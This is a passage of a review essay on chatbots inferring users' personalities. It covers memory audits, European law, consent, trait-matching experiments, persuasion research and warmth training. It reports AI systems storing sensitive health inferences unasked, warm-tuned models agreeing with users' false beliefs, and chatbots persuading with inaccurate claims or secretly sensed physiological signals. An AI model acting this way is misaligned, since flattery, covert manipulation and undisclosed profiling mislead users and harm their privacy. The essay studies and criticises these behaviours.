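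ChatGPT has made a similar mistake when saving users' symptoms to memory. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) examined 7,051 saved memories from 766 people in the same four countries. Some memories turned a passing question about a cough and a fever into a statement that the user had a persistent illness. Others recorded treatment for opioid addiction or severe depression. The researchers found health information in 41% of the memories, but that figure is probably too high, because their classifier gave 82% of the memories its lowest score, meaning no privacy risk. It rated nearly 4% as high or extreme risks, and even one such memory can do a lot of damage.

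Users seldom asked for these notes. Zaman and Hoque found that an explicit request preceded fewer than 5% of them. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) found such requests for 4% of 2,050 memories, which belonged to users mostly in Europe and the United States. Both teams searched for phrases such as "remember this", so they will have missed requests worded differently, but probably too few to change the conclusion.

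Dash and colleagues also classified the memories by content. About half recorded something psychological, such as a user's fear of failure over career decisions. About 7% contained data in the categories that European law protects most strictly, and 35% of the participants had health information in at least one memory. OpenAI's published policy was that ChatGPT should not store sensitive details unless the user asked. Invention was not the main problem, since 84% of the memories followed directly from what users had said. But a memory that was accurate when stored can become outdated as the user changes.

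Both audits cover an older version of ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI has since introduced "dreaming", a background process that combines many conversations into an updated picture of the user. This could correct old notes, because later chats may show that the cough or the panic has passed. It could also make a mistake harder to trace to the message that caused it.

A stored neuroticism score is a hint about a user's mental health, because people high in neuroticism are more vulnerable to depression and anxiety disorders. An employer or insurer that saw "very high neuroticism" might treat it as a diagnosis, even though the system never made one and the studies above suggest that the score could easily be wrong.

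Such a label could spread far beyond the original conversation. Zaman and Garimella point out that companies share chat logs with researchers, keep them under court orders and prepare them for advertising, usually after removing names. Their experiment shows that a model can still infer a good deal from logs without names or direct statements. Zaman and Hoque add more ordinary risks, such as a hacked account or a shared family tablet. A profile with low accuracy can still do harm, because an estimate that is right 58% of the time may be useful to somebody who sends a million messages, even though it is nearly useless for comforting one person.

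### What European law covers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), applies to most of this profiling. It defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate "certain personal aspects" of someone, such as by analysing or predicting their health, preferences or behaviour. A program that scores a named user's neuroticism from their chats easily fits this definition. Because the definition covers predictions, it applies even if the user never stated the trait or the estimate may be wrong.

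A company may profile its users, but it needs a legal basis, must tell them about the profiling, and must respect their rights to see, correct and, in many cases, delete their data. A separate rule restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Choosing a gentler tone will rarely count as such a decision, but deciding whether to direct a suicidal user to emergency help might.

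The GDPR gives stronger protection to health data, including data about mental health. Companies may process such data only on specific grounds, and for a chatbot the most obvious is the user's explicit consent. The regulation's preamble, reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, applies the same caution to profiling based on health data. Data fall under the definition if they reveal something about a person's health, whether or not that person supplied them. A note describing a user as "probably depressed" therefore looks like health data even if a model inferred it. A neuroticism score is less clear. A middling score reveals little, but an extreme score that a company uses to decide who needs emotional support comes close to a statement about mental health, so a cautious developer would treat it as health data.

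The EU's AI Act has special rules for emotion recognition systems, including a ban on most uses in workplaces and schools, but the rules probably don't cover a chatbot that concludes from the typed words "I feel sick" that a student is frightened. The Act defines emotion recognition systems as those that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, which come from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. A face, a tone of voice or a typing rhythm can supply such data, but the meaning of a typed sentence doesn't appear to.

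The same chatbot in voice mode could fall within the definition if it inferred fear from a shaking voice. But the definition refers to emotions and intentions, and a lasting trait such as neuroticism is neither. The law therefore seems to regulate detecting a moment of fear in someone's voice more closely than labelling them a fearful person from years of messages. The GDPR still applies to both, and the AI Act has separate bans on manipulation.

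### What consent would take

A user's comfort with a conversation is poor evidence that they consent to being profiled. People found talking to Peters and colleagues' chatbot about as natural and pleasant when it was secretly assessing their personalities as when it was only getting to know them. The researchers had told participants that they were talking to an AI, but not what the study was for. If people can't notice an assessment, the company has to tell them about it beforehand.

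People may not object to being profiled once they know about it. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences drawn from their own chat histories. The participants were more often curious than upset, though most were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Some inferences seemed wrong or distorted, while others were accurate but users wanted them hidden or saw no reason for the system to have them. The study was small, and people who dislike profiling may be less willing to share their chat history, so the general public may be warier.

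Those reactions suggest that a consent request should explain that the chatbot would estimate how easily the student gets anxious and use the estimate to decide how much to reassure them. It should also say that such estimates are often wrong. "We use your chats to personalise your experience" is too vague. The student should be able to refuse and still get good help. The company should also ask at a calm moment, since a student who is frightened at 11 p.m. will probably agree just to get an answer.

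Users would then need to see the profile and the evidence for it. Monteiro and colleagues built a research tool that lists each inference with a confidence score and links it to the messages behind it. A student who saw "prone to anxiety" next to fourteen messages about a thesis defence would see that the tool had mistaken stress about one event for a trait. ChatGPT has let users view and delete saved memories, but Zaman and Hoque complain that the controls are buried in a settings menu. In their tests, a notice that memory had changed didn't always appear.

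If a user sees an inferred trait score and says "I'm not an anxious person", the system should normally accept the correction, because researchers judge these scores by how well they match what people say about themselves. People can be wrong about themselves, but scores that correlate with self-reports at .25 are too inaccurate to justify overruling them. A user who is willing to check a profile could also answer the ten questions directly in a minute or two, and the system would not need to read their old chats.

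If the company deletes the label "prone to anxiety" but keeps the conversations, the same program can produce the label again the next night. Dash and colleagues trained other models to imitate ChatGPT's memory from users' messages, and found that extracting notes from every message would reveal more sensitive information than ChatGPT had saved. Deletion therefore also has to stop the system from inferring the trait again, and remove any style rules and copies that depend on it. Labels could also expire unless the user renews them, which would remove many that were inferred during a bad week without anyone having to remember to check.

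As another form of protection, Dash and colleagues offer a tool that rewords a message to reveal less before it reaches the chatbot. Over 94% of the reworded messages no longer linked the sensitive information to the user. This would work well for a question about a drug's side effects but badly for emotional support, where the sensitive part is often what the user wants to talk about.

Consent to one use of inferred traits shouldn't cover other uses. Monteiro and colleagues' participants were generally comfortable with the chatbot's provider using inferences to improve conversations, but much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps having them. A student who agrees to a gentler tone before an exam hasn't agreed to let the provider tell a sleeping pill company about their anxiety.

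## Experiments that matched an AI's manner to the user's personality

Even with the user's consent and an accurate profile, tailoring helps only if people do better with a manner matched to their traits. Experiments with chatbots can test this more directly than the therapy trials did. Most start from similarity-attraction, an old idea in social psychology that people like others who resemble them.

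In 1961 the psychologist Donn Byrne studied whether people like others who share their attitudes, and later reviews confirmed that similarity and liking tend to go together. Clifford Nass and Kwan Min Lee tested in 2000 whether this effect extended to computer-generated speech. *Vibe Check* (Rahman and Desai, 2026) reports that extraverted users preferred an extraverted voice in one experiment, but that the effect was weaker when the computer communicated by text. Also in 2000, Isbister and Nass found that people tended to prefer an on-screen character whose personality complemented their own.

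A model can mirror a trait by behaving as the user does, such as being lively with an extravert, or complement it by supplying what the user lacks, such as calm for an anxious user. In the Zurich Model system described earlier, the rules for extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness mostly mirror the user, while the rule for neuroticism complements the user by comforting those who worry. Evidence for similarity-attraction would therefore support the first four rules but not the neuroticism rule, which matters most in a crisis.

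*The Artificial Personality Model* (Dregger, Petz and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence for both similarity and complementarity, and suggests that which one people prefer may depend on the machine's role. For example, someone might like a companion that resembles them but an adviser that doesn't. This is plausible, but it could be used to explain almost any result afterwards, so researchers need to predict which kind of match will help before they run the experiment.

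### A thousand short debates

In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) recruited 1,000 people to represent the UK population and measured their extraversion with 12 questionnaire items. Each participant then debated GPT-5 for three to five minutes on one of five topics, such as space exploration or higher taxes on the rich. The researchers randomly instructed the model to be extraverted or introverted, and to argue for or against the proposal. Afterwards, participants rated the model from 1 to 5 on several qualities. The researchers had predicted, in a plan registered in advance, that shared opinions and similar personalities would each raise the ratings.

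Participants did trust a model more when it shared their opinions. For each additional point of support for a proposal, on a scale from -2 to 2, their trust in a model that argued for it rose by 0.29 points, and their trust in a model that argued against it fell by 0.24. They also found a model more competent, warmer and more satisfying to talk to when it agreed with them.

Similarity between the model's personality and the user's had little effect on ratings and, if anything, lowered them. Introverts and extraverts rated the extraverted model about equally, but introverts rated the introverted model lower than extraverts did. The table shows the average ratings implied by the team's regression results for people one point above and one point below the middle of the extraversion scale, which also runs from -2 to 2.

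| Rating | Extraverts, extraverted model | Extraverts, introverted model | Introverts, extraverted model | Introverts, introverted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.90 | 3.99 | 3.91 | 3.64 |
| Trust | 3.39 | 3.56 | 3.47 | 3.17 |
| Satisfaction | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.53 | 3.12 |

Both groups were at least as satisfied with the extraverted model as with the introverted one, so on satisfaction alone a developer should give it to everyone. Each group, however, trusted the model with the opposite personality slightly more. If users were split evenly between the two groups, giving everyone the opposite model would produce an average trust rating of 3.51, compared with 3.43 if everyone got the extraverted model. That gain of 0.08 depends entirely on extraverts trusting the introverted model slightly more, a difference probably too small to distinguish from chance.

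The paper gives conflicting results on whether people in general preferred one of the models. The text reports that the difference in average satisfaction was not significant (p = .064), but the regression table shows a difference of 0.229 with a standard error of 0.065, which would be highly significant.

Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts may struggle to keep a conversation going with a quiet partner. People may also have come to expect chatbots to be outgoing. Participants may also have been reacting to something other than introversion. On a personality questionnaire, the introverted version of the model also scored as less agreeable and more prone to negative emotion, and participants rated it less warm (3.03 against 3.42). The team didn't ask participants whether the model seemed introverted.

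A sample of 1,000 people is enough to reliably detect an interaction (a difference of differences) of about 0.35 standard deviations, by the formula used earlier for the alcohol trials. The experiment could have missed a smaller interaction, but matching would then raise average ratings by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. This applies only to extraversion in a debate with a stranger's program, and a frightened student might react differently. Still, a developer who wanted higher ratings would gain more by making the model agree with people than by making its personality resemble theirs.

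### Planning a day in New York

*Vibe Check* tested similarity on all five traits at once. Rahman and Desai, who also proposed the "fluid personality" framework, had 150 American adults spend up to ten minutes planning a day trip to New York with GPT-4o. Fifty people used an assistant with low levels of every trait, fifty used one with medium levels, and fifty used one with high levels. (The researchers counted emotional stability in place of neuroticism, so the "high" assistant was calm as well as outgoing.)

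The medium assistant did best. It beat the low one on all six ratings, including trust and enjoyment, and beat the high one on likeability and perceived intelligence. Participants described the low assistant as flat, and one compared the high assistant to a "teenage cheerleader".

Earlier experiments had mostly sorted each pair of user and machine into "match" or "mismatch". Rahman and Desai instead calculated how similar they were:

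Alignment = 1 − √(Σ(Pᵢ − Cᵢ)²) / √80

Here Pᵢ is the participant's score on trait i, from 1 to 5, and Cᵢ is the assistant's setting for that trait, which is 1, 3 or 5. The sum covers all five traits. The largest possible distance is √80, so a score of 1 means identical personalities and 0 means complete opposites.

Alignment correlated with all six ratings, at .23 to .30, but it depends heavily on which assistant a person was given. Someone who scores 4 for openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness and 3 for extraversion and emotional stability would have an alignment of .81 with the medium assistant, .63 with the high one and .34 with the low one. Most people are nearer the middle than the extremes on at least some traits, so the medium assistant will usually be the closest match. People may have liked the medium assistant because it resembled them, or because they disliked flat and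 gushing assistants whatever their own personality.

To separate these explanations, the researchers checked whether alignment still predicted ratings after accounting for which assistant participants had used. Alignment explained at most an additional 2.5% of the variation in ratings, and only the result for trust was statistically significant, by a narrow margin (p = .049). Grouping participants by alignment doesn't separate the explanations either, because 77% of the "well-aligned" group had used the medium assistant and 98% of the "globally misaligned" group had used the low one. Rahman and Desai still regard alignment as an important design target and think a larger sample might confirm its effect, but their results better support using a moderate manner with everyone.

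The alignment score is also a poor guide to emotional support because it is highest when the assistant is most similar to the user. On emotional stability, an anxious user's best match would be an assistant set to be unstable, and a calm assistant would count as a mismatch.

The earlier experiments that Rahman and Desai review had mixed results. Shumanov and Johnson found that customers were more engaged and more willing to buy when a service chatbot's extraversion matched theirs. Gnewuch and colleagues found that people disclosed more to a chatbot about as dominant as they were. But Spagnolli and colleagues found no significant benefit from matching a text-based health assistant to users' Big Five profiles. Amin Kuhail and colleagues tested an adviser on three traits and found an effect mainly for extraversion, with no strong effect for agreeableness or conscientiousness.

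Völkel and Kaya found that agreeable users especially appreciated an agreeable chatbot, but most users disliked the disagreeable one, whatever their own personality. This looks like another ordinal interaction, so a developer would have little reason to give anyone the disagreeable version.

### Exercise messages with and without a personality profile

Matching might take more than one conversation to work. Hofer, Haag and colleagues (2026), in *Personality as Relational Infrastructure*, looked for such effects in messages encouraging exercise. They asked 90 people to recall five moments from the past week, including their mood, stress and surroundings. Eight versions of GPT-4o then decided whether to send a message at each moment, and wrote one if so. Four of the eight had the person's Big Five scores. Participants rated 2,345 messages, or about 26 each.

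On every measure, there was no detectable difference between how a person rated messages written with their personality scores and how they rated messages written without them. However, people who happened to receive a larger share of messages written with their scores gave more favourable ratings overall on 14 of 17 measures, including how personal, appropriate and professional the messages were. Hofer and colleagues suggest that a familiar way of speaking may build rapport gradually, but they adopted this explanation after seeing the results.

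There are good reasons to doubt it. The share of personality-informed messages varied only from 40% to 57%, a difference of four or five messages out of 26. So few extra messages seem unlikely to change someone's overall opinion if each one was no better than the rest. The team also didn't assign the shares at random, since they depended on when each version of the model sent a message. Most of the variation in ratings came from stable differences between people, so the pattern could have arisen if a few generous raters happened to receive slightly more personality-informed messages. Participants also judged messages for moments that had already passed, which left little opportunity for rapport to develop.

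Perceived empathy, the measure closest to emotional style, showed no effect in either analysis. No participants in the study received messages written for a different personality, so even a clear benefit might have come from the model having more information. Hofer and colleagues mention an earlier study in which a chatbot that imitated users' language without a coherent persona did worse than one that didn't adapt. That result supports giving a chatbot a steady character more than it supports mirroring users.

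### Experiments that changed an AI's manner for everyone

Some experiments measure the average effect of a chatbot's manner without matching it to the user. Dregger and colleagues ran three, with 395 people in total. In one, 172 people asked a chatbot for film recommendations. Their average satisfaction was 2.77 when it used aggressive humour, 3.51 when it used friendly humour, and 3.68 when it had no instructions about personality. In another, participants watched a video of a chatbot handling a returned package, and those who saw a very unhelpful one were much less willing to use it. In the third, making a chatbot more robotic or more human-like had no significant effect on how people rated the experience or on their trust in its advice about suspicious emails. A developer can avoid rudeness and unhelpfulness without estimating anybody's personality, though the team didn't test whether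 some kinds of people enjoy aggressive humour.

The emails experiment also made it less clear what "similar personality" means for a chatbot. When 135 participants rated the chatbot on a Big Five questionnaire designed for people, their answers to questions about the same trait were only weakly related. Researchers usually want internal consistency of at least .7, but it was .25 for extraversion and only .53 for openness, the highest of the five. In the team's own questionnaire for chatbots, extraversion didn't emerge as a separate trait. The sample was small, but if people don't see a chatbot's liveliness, assertiveness and sociability as parts of one trait, matching its "extraversion" to a user's may not make it seem similar to that user.

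*Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 290 real users with simulated ones in conversations where the AI's goals partly conflicted with the user's. In simulated job negotiations, the user's extraversion and agreeableness had the largest effects. With real people, the AI's features mattered more, especially whether it revealed its reasoning. The sample may explain part of this difference, since only 25 of the 290 people were low in agreeableness, while the team had set the simulated users' traits to high or low. Still, the difference suggests that tests on simulated users may exaggerate how much personality matters. In one scenario, making the AI warmer raised a language model's rating of how well the conversation had achieved its goals, but lowered the users' own ratings of this and of the AI's truthfulness.

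The result that looks most favourable to personality matching comes from a study of only 32 people. In *Personality Matters*, Yunusov, Chen and colleagues (2025) had them work with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. "Rationals" strongly preferred GPT-4 and "idealists" favoured Claude. These labels come from the Keirsey system, which sorts people into four types instead of measuring the Big Five, and the study had only eight people of each type. The two models differ in ability as well as manner, so the preferences may have had little to do with style.

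### What the experiments measured

| Experiment | People | Task | Contact with the AI | Match tested | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eder and colleagues | 1,000 | Debating a public issue | 3 to 5 minutes | Extraversion | Trust, competence, warmth, satisfaction |
| Rahman and Desai | 150 | Planning a day trip | Up to 10 minutes | Similarity on all five traits | Trust, enjoyment, likeability and others |
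| Hofer and colleagues | 90 | Judging exercise messages | About 26 messages | Messages written with Big Five scores | Relevance, empathy, emotional reactions |
| Dregger and colleagues | 395 | Films, a returned package, suspicious emails | A short chat or video | None | Satisfaction, willingness to use it again |
| Cohen and colleagues | 290 | Negotiating or seeking information | Up to 20 turns | None, but measured two traits | Negotiation results, opinions of the AI |
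| Yunusov and colleagues | 32 | Writing, data analysis, information retrieval | Four tasks | None, but compared four types | Preference between two models |

None of these experiments measured people's wellbeing after giving them emotional support chosen to fit their traits. Participants mostly did practical or argumentative tasks, and the researchers mostly measured opinions of the AI formed within minutes. Someone can like a chatbot after planning a day trip with it without learning how it would comfort them after a bereavement. We also can't tell from first impressions whether the student with the thesis defence slept better or remembered the slides.

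The experiments also focused mostly on extraversion, which is easy to express in text through exclamation marks and chatty questions. Neuroticism matters more for reassurance, but the only experiment that varied the assistant's emotional stability also varied the other four traits. The results therefore weaken the argument that people want a chatbot like themselves, but they provide little evidence about whether worriers need more comfort than other people.

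### A trial that could settle the question

A decisive trial of that claim could randomly assign participants to five groups after they complete a neuroticism questionnaire. All the groups would use the same language model for help with their own problems.

| Group | How the model chooses its style |
|---|---|
| Fixed | Uses one moderately warm, frank style with everyone |
| Responsive | Adjusts to what the user writes in each message |
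| Chosen | Starts with the style the user picks, and changes it on request |
| Right profile | Also adjusts to each message, but leans towards reassurance for users high in neuroticism and towards practical help for the rest |
| Wrong profile | Does the same with the two leanings swapped |

The wrong-profile group is essential because its model would have instructions as detailed as those in the right-profile group, so a difference in results between the two could only come from the match. Both kinds of user would receive both styles, so the two groups would also provide the four averages needed to check for a crossover.

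Comparing the right-profile group with the responsive group would show whether knowing the user's trait adds anything to reading the message. If both profile groups did better than the responsive group, the extra instructions would be helping no matter whom they were written for. The chosen group would show whether asking people works as well as measuring their traits, and the fixed group would show whether adapting is worthwhile at all.

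The trial would need about 1,570 people in each group, or 7,850 in total, to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups with 80% power. A smaller team could begin with only the two profile groups. In a symmetrical crossover, the right profile beats the wrong one by twice as much as it beats a single style for everyone, so a benefit of 0.1 over the single style would appear as a gap of 0.2 between the two profile groups. Detecting that gap would take about 780 people in total. If even this comparison showed no gap, there would be little reason to expect much from tailoring by neuroticism.

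The trial should last at least a month. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) describes a precedent. Each day for 28 days, participants completed a short survey and received a message from one of five systems, chosen at random. The study enrolled 93 people, but only 54 took part actively. At that rate, a five-group trial would have to recruit about 13,500 people to have 7,850 active participants. Switching systems daily works well for studying immediate reactions, and could show which style leaves people coping better the next morning. To measure a change in wellbeing over a month, the trial would have to keep each participant in the same group throughout.

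The researchers should choose one main outcome in advance, such as how well people are coping with the problem they brought, and measure it at four weeks and again some months later. They should also record satisfaction, to see whether the style people like is the one that helps them. They should follow up participants who stop using the chatbot, because a badly matched style may have driven them away, and counting only those who stayed could hide that harm.

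Expectations could distort the results if participants knew that a model had been personalised for them. The team could tell everyone that the chatbot's manner may vary and ask them beforehand which style they would prefer. The answers would also show whether people high in neuroticism say they want more reassurance. Every group would need the same safeguards for emergencies, and the mismatched style would have to be one that a sensible helper might use.

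This trial would use questionnaire scores instead of guesses, to give tailoring the best chance of helping. If tailoring still didn't help, there would be no point in inferring neuroticism from chats for this purpose. If it did help, a second trial should use inferred scores, because inferences as accurate as those from ordinary interviews might preserve a quarter of the benefit or less.

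## Persuasion, flattery and dependence

A trial like that would show which tone helps worriers cope. If the researchers also recorded who followed the model's advice, the data would also show which tone makes worriers comply, and a company could use that to sell them things. Reassurance that gets a frightened student to stop rereading slides might also get a frightened borrower to stop reading the terms of a loan. Research on which tones comfort people with other traits could also be used to persuade them.

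Some of the risks arise even when no one intends harm. A model trained to be kind may agree with false claims, and people may come to rely on a model that comforts them well.

### When adapting becomes manipulating

All helpers influence people, and most choose their words to suit the listener. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* calls personality-matched political messages "arguably a manipulative tactic" when people are unaware of them and can't control them. Three working tests help to separate manipulation from ordinary tact:

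- **Aim:** does the adaptation serve the user's own goals, or somebody else's?
- **Judgement:** does it give the user something to weigh, or does it work best when they don't think about it, as guilt and false urgency do?
- **Disclosure:** would the user accept the method if the model explained what it had inferred and why it chose those words?

Suppose the student with the thesis defence plans to work until three in the morning. The chatbot has classed them as anxious and eager to please, and it tries to get them to bed. It could say gently that six hours of sleep will help their memory more than another three hours on the slides. Or it could say that it would be terribly worried if they stayed up.

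Both sentences serve the student's aim of doing well, but only the first gives a reason. The second relies on guilt towards a program. Most students would probably not mind being told that the chatbot had spoken gently because they seemed anxious, but many would feel used if told that it had mentioned worrying because their profile suggested they hate letting people down. The second sentence therefore fails on judgement and disclosure, even if it gets the student to sleep.

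The aim is harder to judge. If the chatbot adds "come back tomorrow and tell me how it went", it may be encouraging the student, or its developer may have trained it to increase return visits. The words are the same in both cases, so an outsider would need to know what the developer rewarded during training.

### Advertisements written for a personality

The consultancy Cambridge Analytica made this kind of targeting notorious. It worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and boasted of swaying voters by inferring their personalities from online data. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, judge that the firm most likely exaggerated. But there was some academic evidence for the idea. *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* describes a field experiment by Matz and colleagues on over 3.5 million people,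 in which Facebook advertisements matched to people's predicted personalities changed what they bought.

Language models then made it cheap to write a separate advertisement for each type of person. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 write pairs of iPhone advertisements, one aimed at people high on a trait and the other at people low on it. They asked 471 people which advertisement in each pair they found more effective. Each additional standard deviation of extraversion was associated with a preference for the advertisement aimed at extraverts that was 0.29 standard deviations stronger. The corresponding figures were 0.20 for conscientiousness, 0.16 for openness and zero for agreeableness.

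In a stricter test, 320 people each saw only one version of the iPhone advertisement. They still rated it more effective when it matched their extraversion (a standardised effect of 0.25), but matching had almost no effect on what they would pay for the phone (0.04, p = .743). An earlier test in the same paper found a difference of $33 per standard deviation of extraversion, but those participants saw several advertisements and could compare them.

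Matz and colleagues left out neuroticism because they expected calm, stable messages to appeal to people both high and low in the trait. If that is right, a persuader has little reason to measure neuroticism and should be calming with everyone. The same may be true of someone offering comfort.

The team also told some participants that an AI had written the advertisements to suit different personalities, and the matching effects did not detectably change. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports the result in its title for political advertisements matched to openness. A technique can therefore keep working on people who know about it, so the disclosure test has to depend on whether people would accept the method, and a notice in a settings menu may not protect them.

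Simchon and colleagues measured smaller effects in politics. About 1,200 people in two studies rated the persuasiveness of real Facebook advertisements on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratings fell by 0.07 or 0.08 points for each standard deviation of mismatch in openness between the person and the advertisement. The drop was 0.03 points for advertisements rewritten by ChatGPT and a statistically insignificant 0.01 for those rewritten by GPT-3.

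The team estimated that replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000. That many votes would be enough to decide a close election, but the simulation counted people as persuaded if they rated an advertisement above the middle of the scale, which is a much lower bar than changing their vote.

### When matching works

The experiments most relevant to emotional style varied the style of a message while keeping its content fixed. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (Xu, Zhou and Zhao, 2026) reports three studies with 618 people in China. In the first, GPT-4 wrote freely for people high or low in openness or conscientiousness, and matching the message to the reader's personality worked in only one of four cases. The model had changed the substance along with the style. Its smartwatch advertisement for people high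 in openness praised art and individuality and barely mentioned what the watch did.

In the second study, the team told GPT-4 which features to mention in both versions. The preferences of people high and low on a trait differed by 0.32 to 0.45 standard deviations in nearly every comparison. The third study covered five more topics and found significant differences of 0.27 to 0.68 standard deviations in 16 of 18 comparisons. This supports the idea that earlier researchers missed matching effects because they varied too much at once. It is also the best evidence here that style alone can be tailored to a trait.

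Even so, some of these results give no reason to match messages to personality. Overall, participants preferred the extraverted advertisement for a music festival by at least 0.65 standard deviations. The preferences of people high and low on a trait never differed by more than 0.68, so introverts' preference can't have been much more than 0.34 below the average, and they too must have preferred the extraverted version. An organiser should send it to everybody. The same reasoning applies to the warm appeal for disaster donations. People high and low on the trait seemed to prefer opposite versions only for bottled water, where participants had no overall preference.

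Most participants in Xu and colleagues' study were young graduates. They compared two short texts side by side, which makes differences in style unusually easy to notice. Participants reported which text made them more inclined to act, but the researchers didn't check whether anyone got a vaccine or bought a watch.

### Persuasion in conversation

A chatbot can answer objections, which an advertisement can't. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated either a person or GPT-4. Some of the opponents were given demographic facts, but not personality traits, about the participant they were debating. GPT-4 with this information was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time, excluding ties.

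That widely quoted figure combines the effect of using an AI with the effect of personalising it. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the information isolates the effect of personalising, and the odds of greater agreement were 48.7% higher with the information. The team originally called this difference significant, but in an *Author Correction* (2026) they corrected a calculation error, which changed the p-value from .04 to .07. The plausible range is from a 2.9% reduction in the odds to a 127.6% increase, so the study can't establish that personalising helped.

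In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. An average persuasive conversation moved people's agreement by 9.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Personalising the conversation added 0.43 points, and no more than 1 point under any of the three methods. To personalise, the models used people's opinions, their reasons for them and, in two of the methods, demographic and political details. The study didn't test Big Five traits.

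Telling a model to use facts and evidence helped much more, increasing persuasion by 2.29 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive. It also made the models less accurate. The share of accurate claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims rather than the source of the persuasion, because a model told to invent information was no more persuasive. Users who worry about manipulation may therefore have more to fear from a large number of plausible claims than from a tone chosen to suit them.

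### Does weak comfort mean weak manipulation?

Supporters of trait-tailoring can argue from these results that if matching a style to someone's traits adds little to comfort, it may add little to manipulation too. Critics can't consistently say that tailoring is too weak to comfort people but strong enough to manipulate them. The debate experiment described earlier fits this argument, since people trusted a model more when it shared their opinions but not when it shared their level of extraversion.

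If trait-matching does little good or harm, it offers little benefit to justify the errors and loss of privacy that come with profiling. Critics can also point out that a profile too inaccurate for comforting one person may still be useful to someone who sends a million messages.

Small effects might also accumulate over a long relationship. Whether they do depends on how fast they fade. Suppose that each conversation adds an amount *a*, and that a share *q* of the earlier effect survives until the next one. The total then approaches:

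a + aq + aq² + … = a / (1 − q)

Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. If the 0.43 points from personalising faded at that rate, with 40% left each month, monthly conversations would eventually add 0.7 points, weekly ones 2.2 and daily ones 14. The daily figure is surely too high, because the hundredth conversation would have to work as well as the first. Still, repeated effects could accumulate, so one-off experiments may be a poor guide to the influence of a companion that somebody talks to every night. Small benefits of well-chosen comfort could build up in the same way.

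A persuader may also do better by ignoring traits and waiting for a moment of weakness. Simchon and colleagues mention that Facebook had technology to detect when teenagers felt "worthless" and "insecure", though it apparently never offered this to advertisers.

In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested something similar with 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets. A chatbot argued against their opinions, sometimes with secret access to their heart rate and pupil size. Participants rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had this secret access. Over the whole study, including conversations after the researchers had revealed the sensing, participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of conversations when it had the signals and 26% when it didn't.

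The sample is tiny, and the researchers told the chatbot to infer the person's state and adapt its tone in only one set of conversations, those where it had the signals. That instruction may have helped more than the data. The chatbot also asked fewer questions in those conversations, which may have made it sound more confident. Giving it another person's heartbeat data would separate these explanations. The result is still a problem for people who prefer that models respond to a person's current state, because a model that reads distress well enough to soothe it can also exploit it.

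### Warmth and false beliefs

Most users will encounter flattery more often than deliberate persuasion. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote the chatbot's side of 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style, keeping the content the same. They trained five models on the rewritten conversations and tested them on general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals, depending on what the user's message contained.

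| The user's message | Extra errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them even when this makes its answers less accurate. In one of the paper's examples, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and agrees. The team also trained three models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, which suggests that the warmth caused the warm models' extra errors.

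Shi, Mehreen and colleagues disagree in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026). They trained models on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection. Models trained on the original answers, with no change of tone, lost at least as much accuracy as those trained on the warm version. For example, the small model Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 0.39 to 0.25 on a mathematics test after training on the original answers. Shi and colleagues mainly blame the mismatch between the training conversations and the tests.

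The two studies' results may conflict because their controls differ. Ibrahim and colleagues compared warm rewriting with cold rewriting. Shi and colleagues' control used unrewritten answers from an older ChatGPT, which may have taught the models to imitate a weaker chatbot. Their study also allows a fairer comparison, between answers rewritten to be warm throughout and answers rewritten in a tone suited to each task. The task-suited version scored higher on a test of honesty for all three models (0.70 against 0.42 for Llama), but results on other tests were mixed, and the uniformly warm version was clearly better at counselling.

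Both studies therefore suggest that warmth is risky when a model applies it to everything. A rule that gives worriers extra comfort applies warmth to everything they ask, including questions about drug doses. Worriers probably also express sadness more often, and warm training did some of its greatest harm when users expressed sadness.

The Zurich Model system relies on instructions instead of training. Ibrahim and colleagues found that instructions to be warm had weaker and less consistent effects than training did. But when users stated false beliefs, accuracy fell by up to 14 points for one model and 12 for another.

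### Profiles, memory and flattery

Knowing more about the user can have a similar effect. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of chats from each of 38 American students. They then gave models accounts of personal conflicts and checked whether the replies acknowledged that the writer had done anything wrong.

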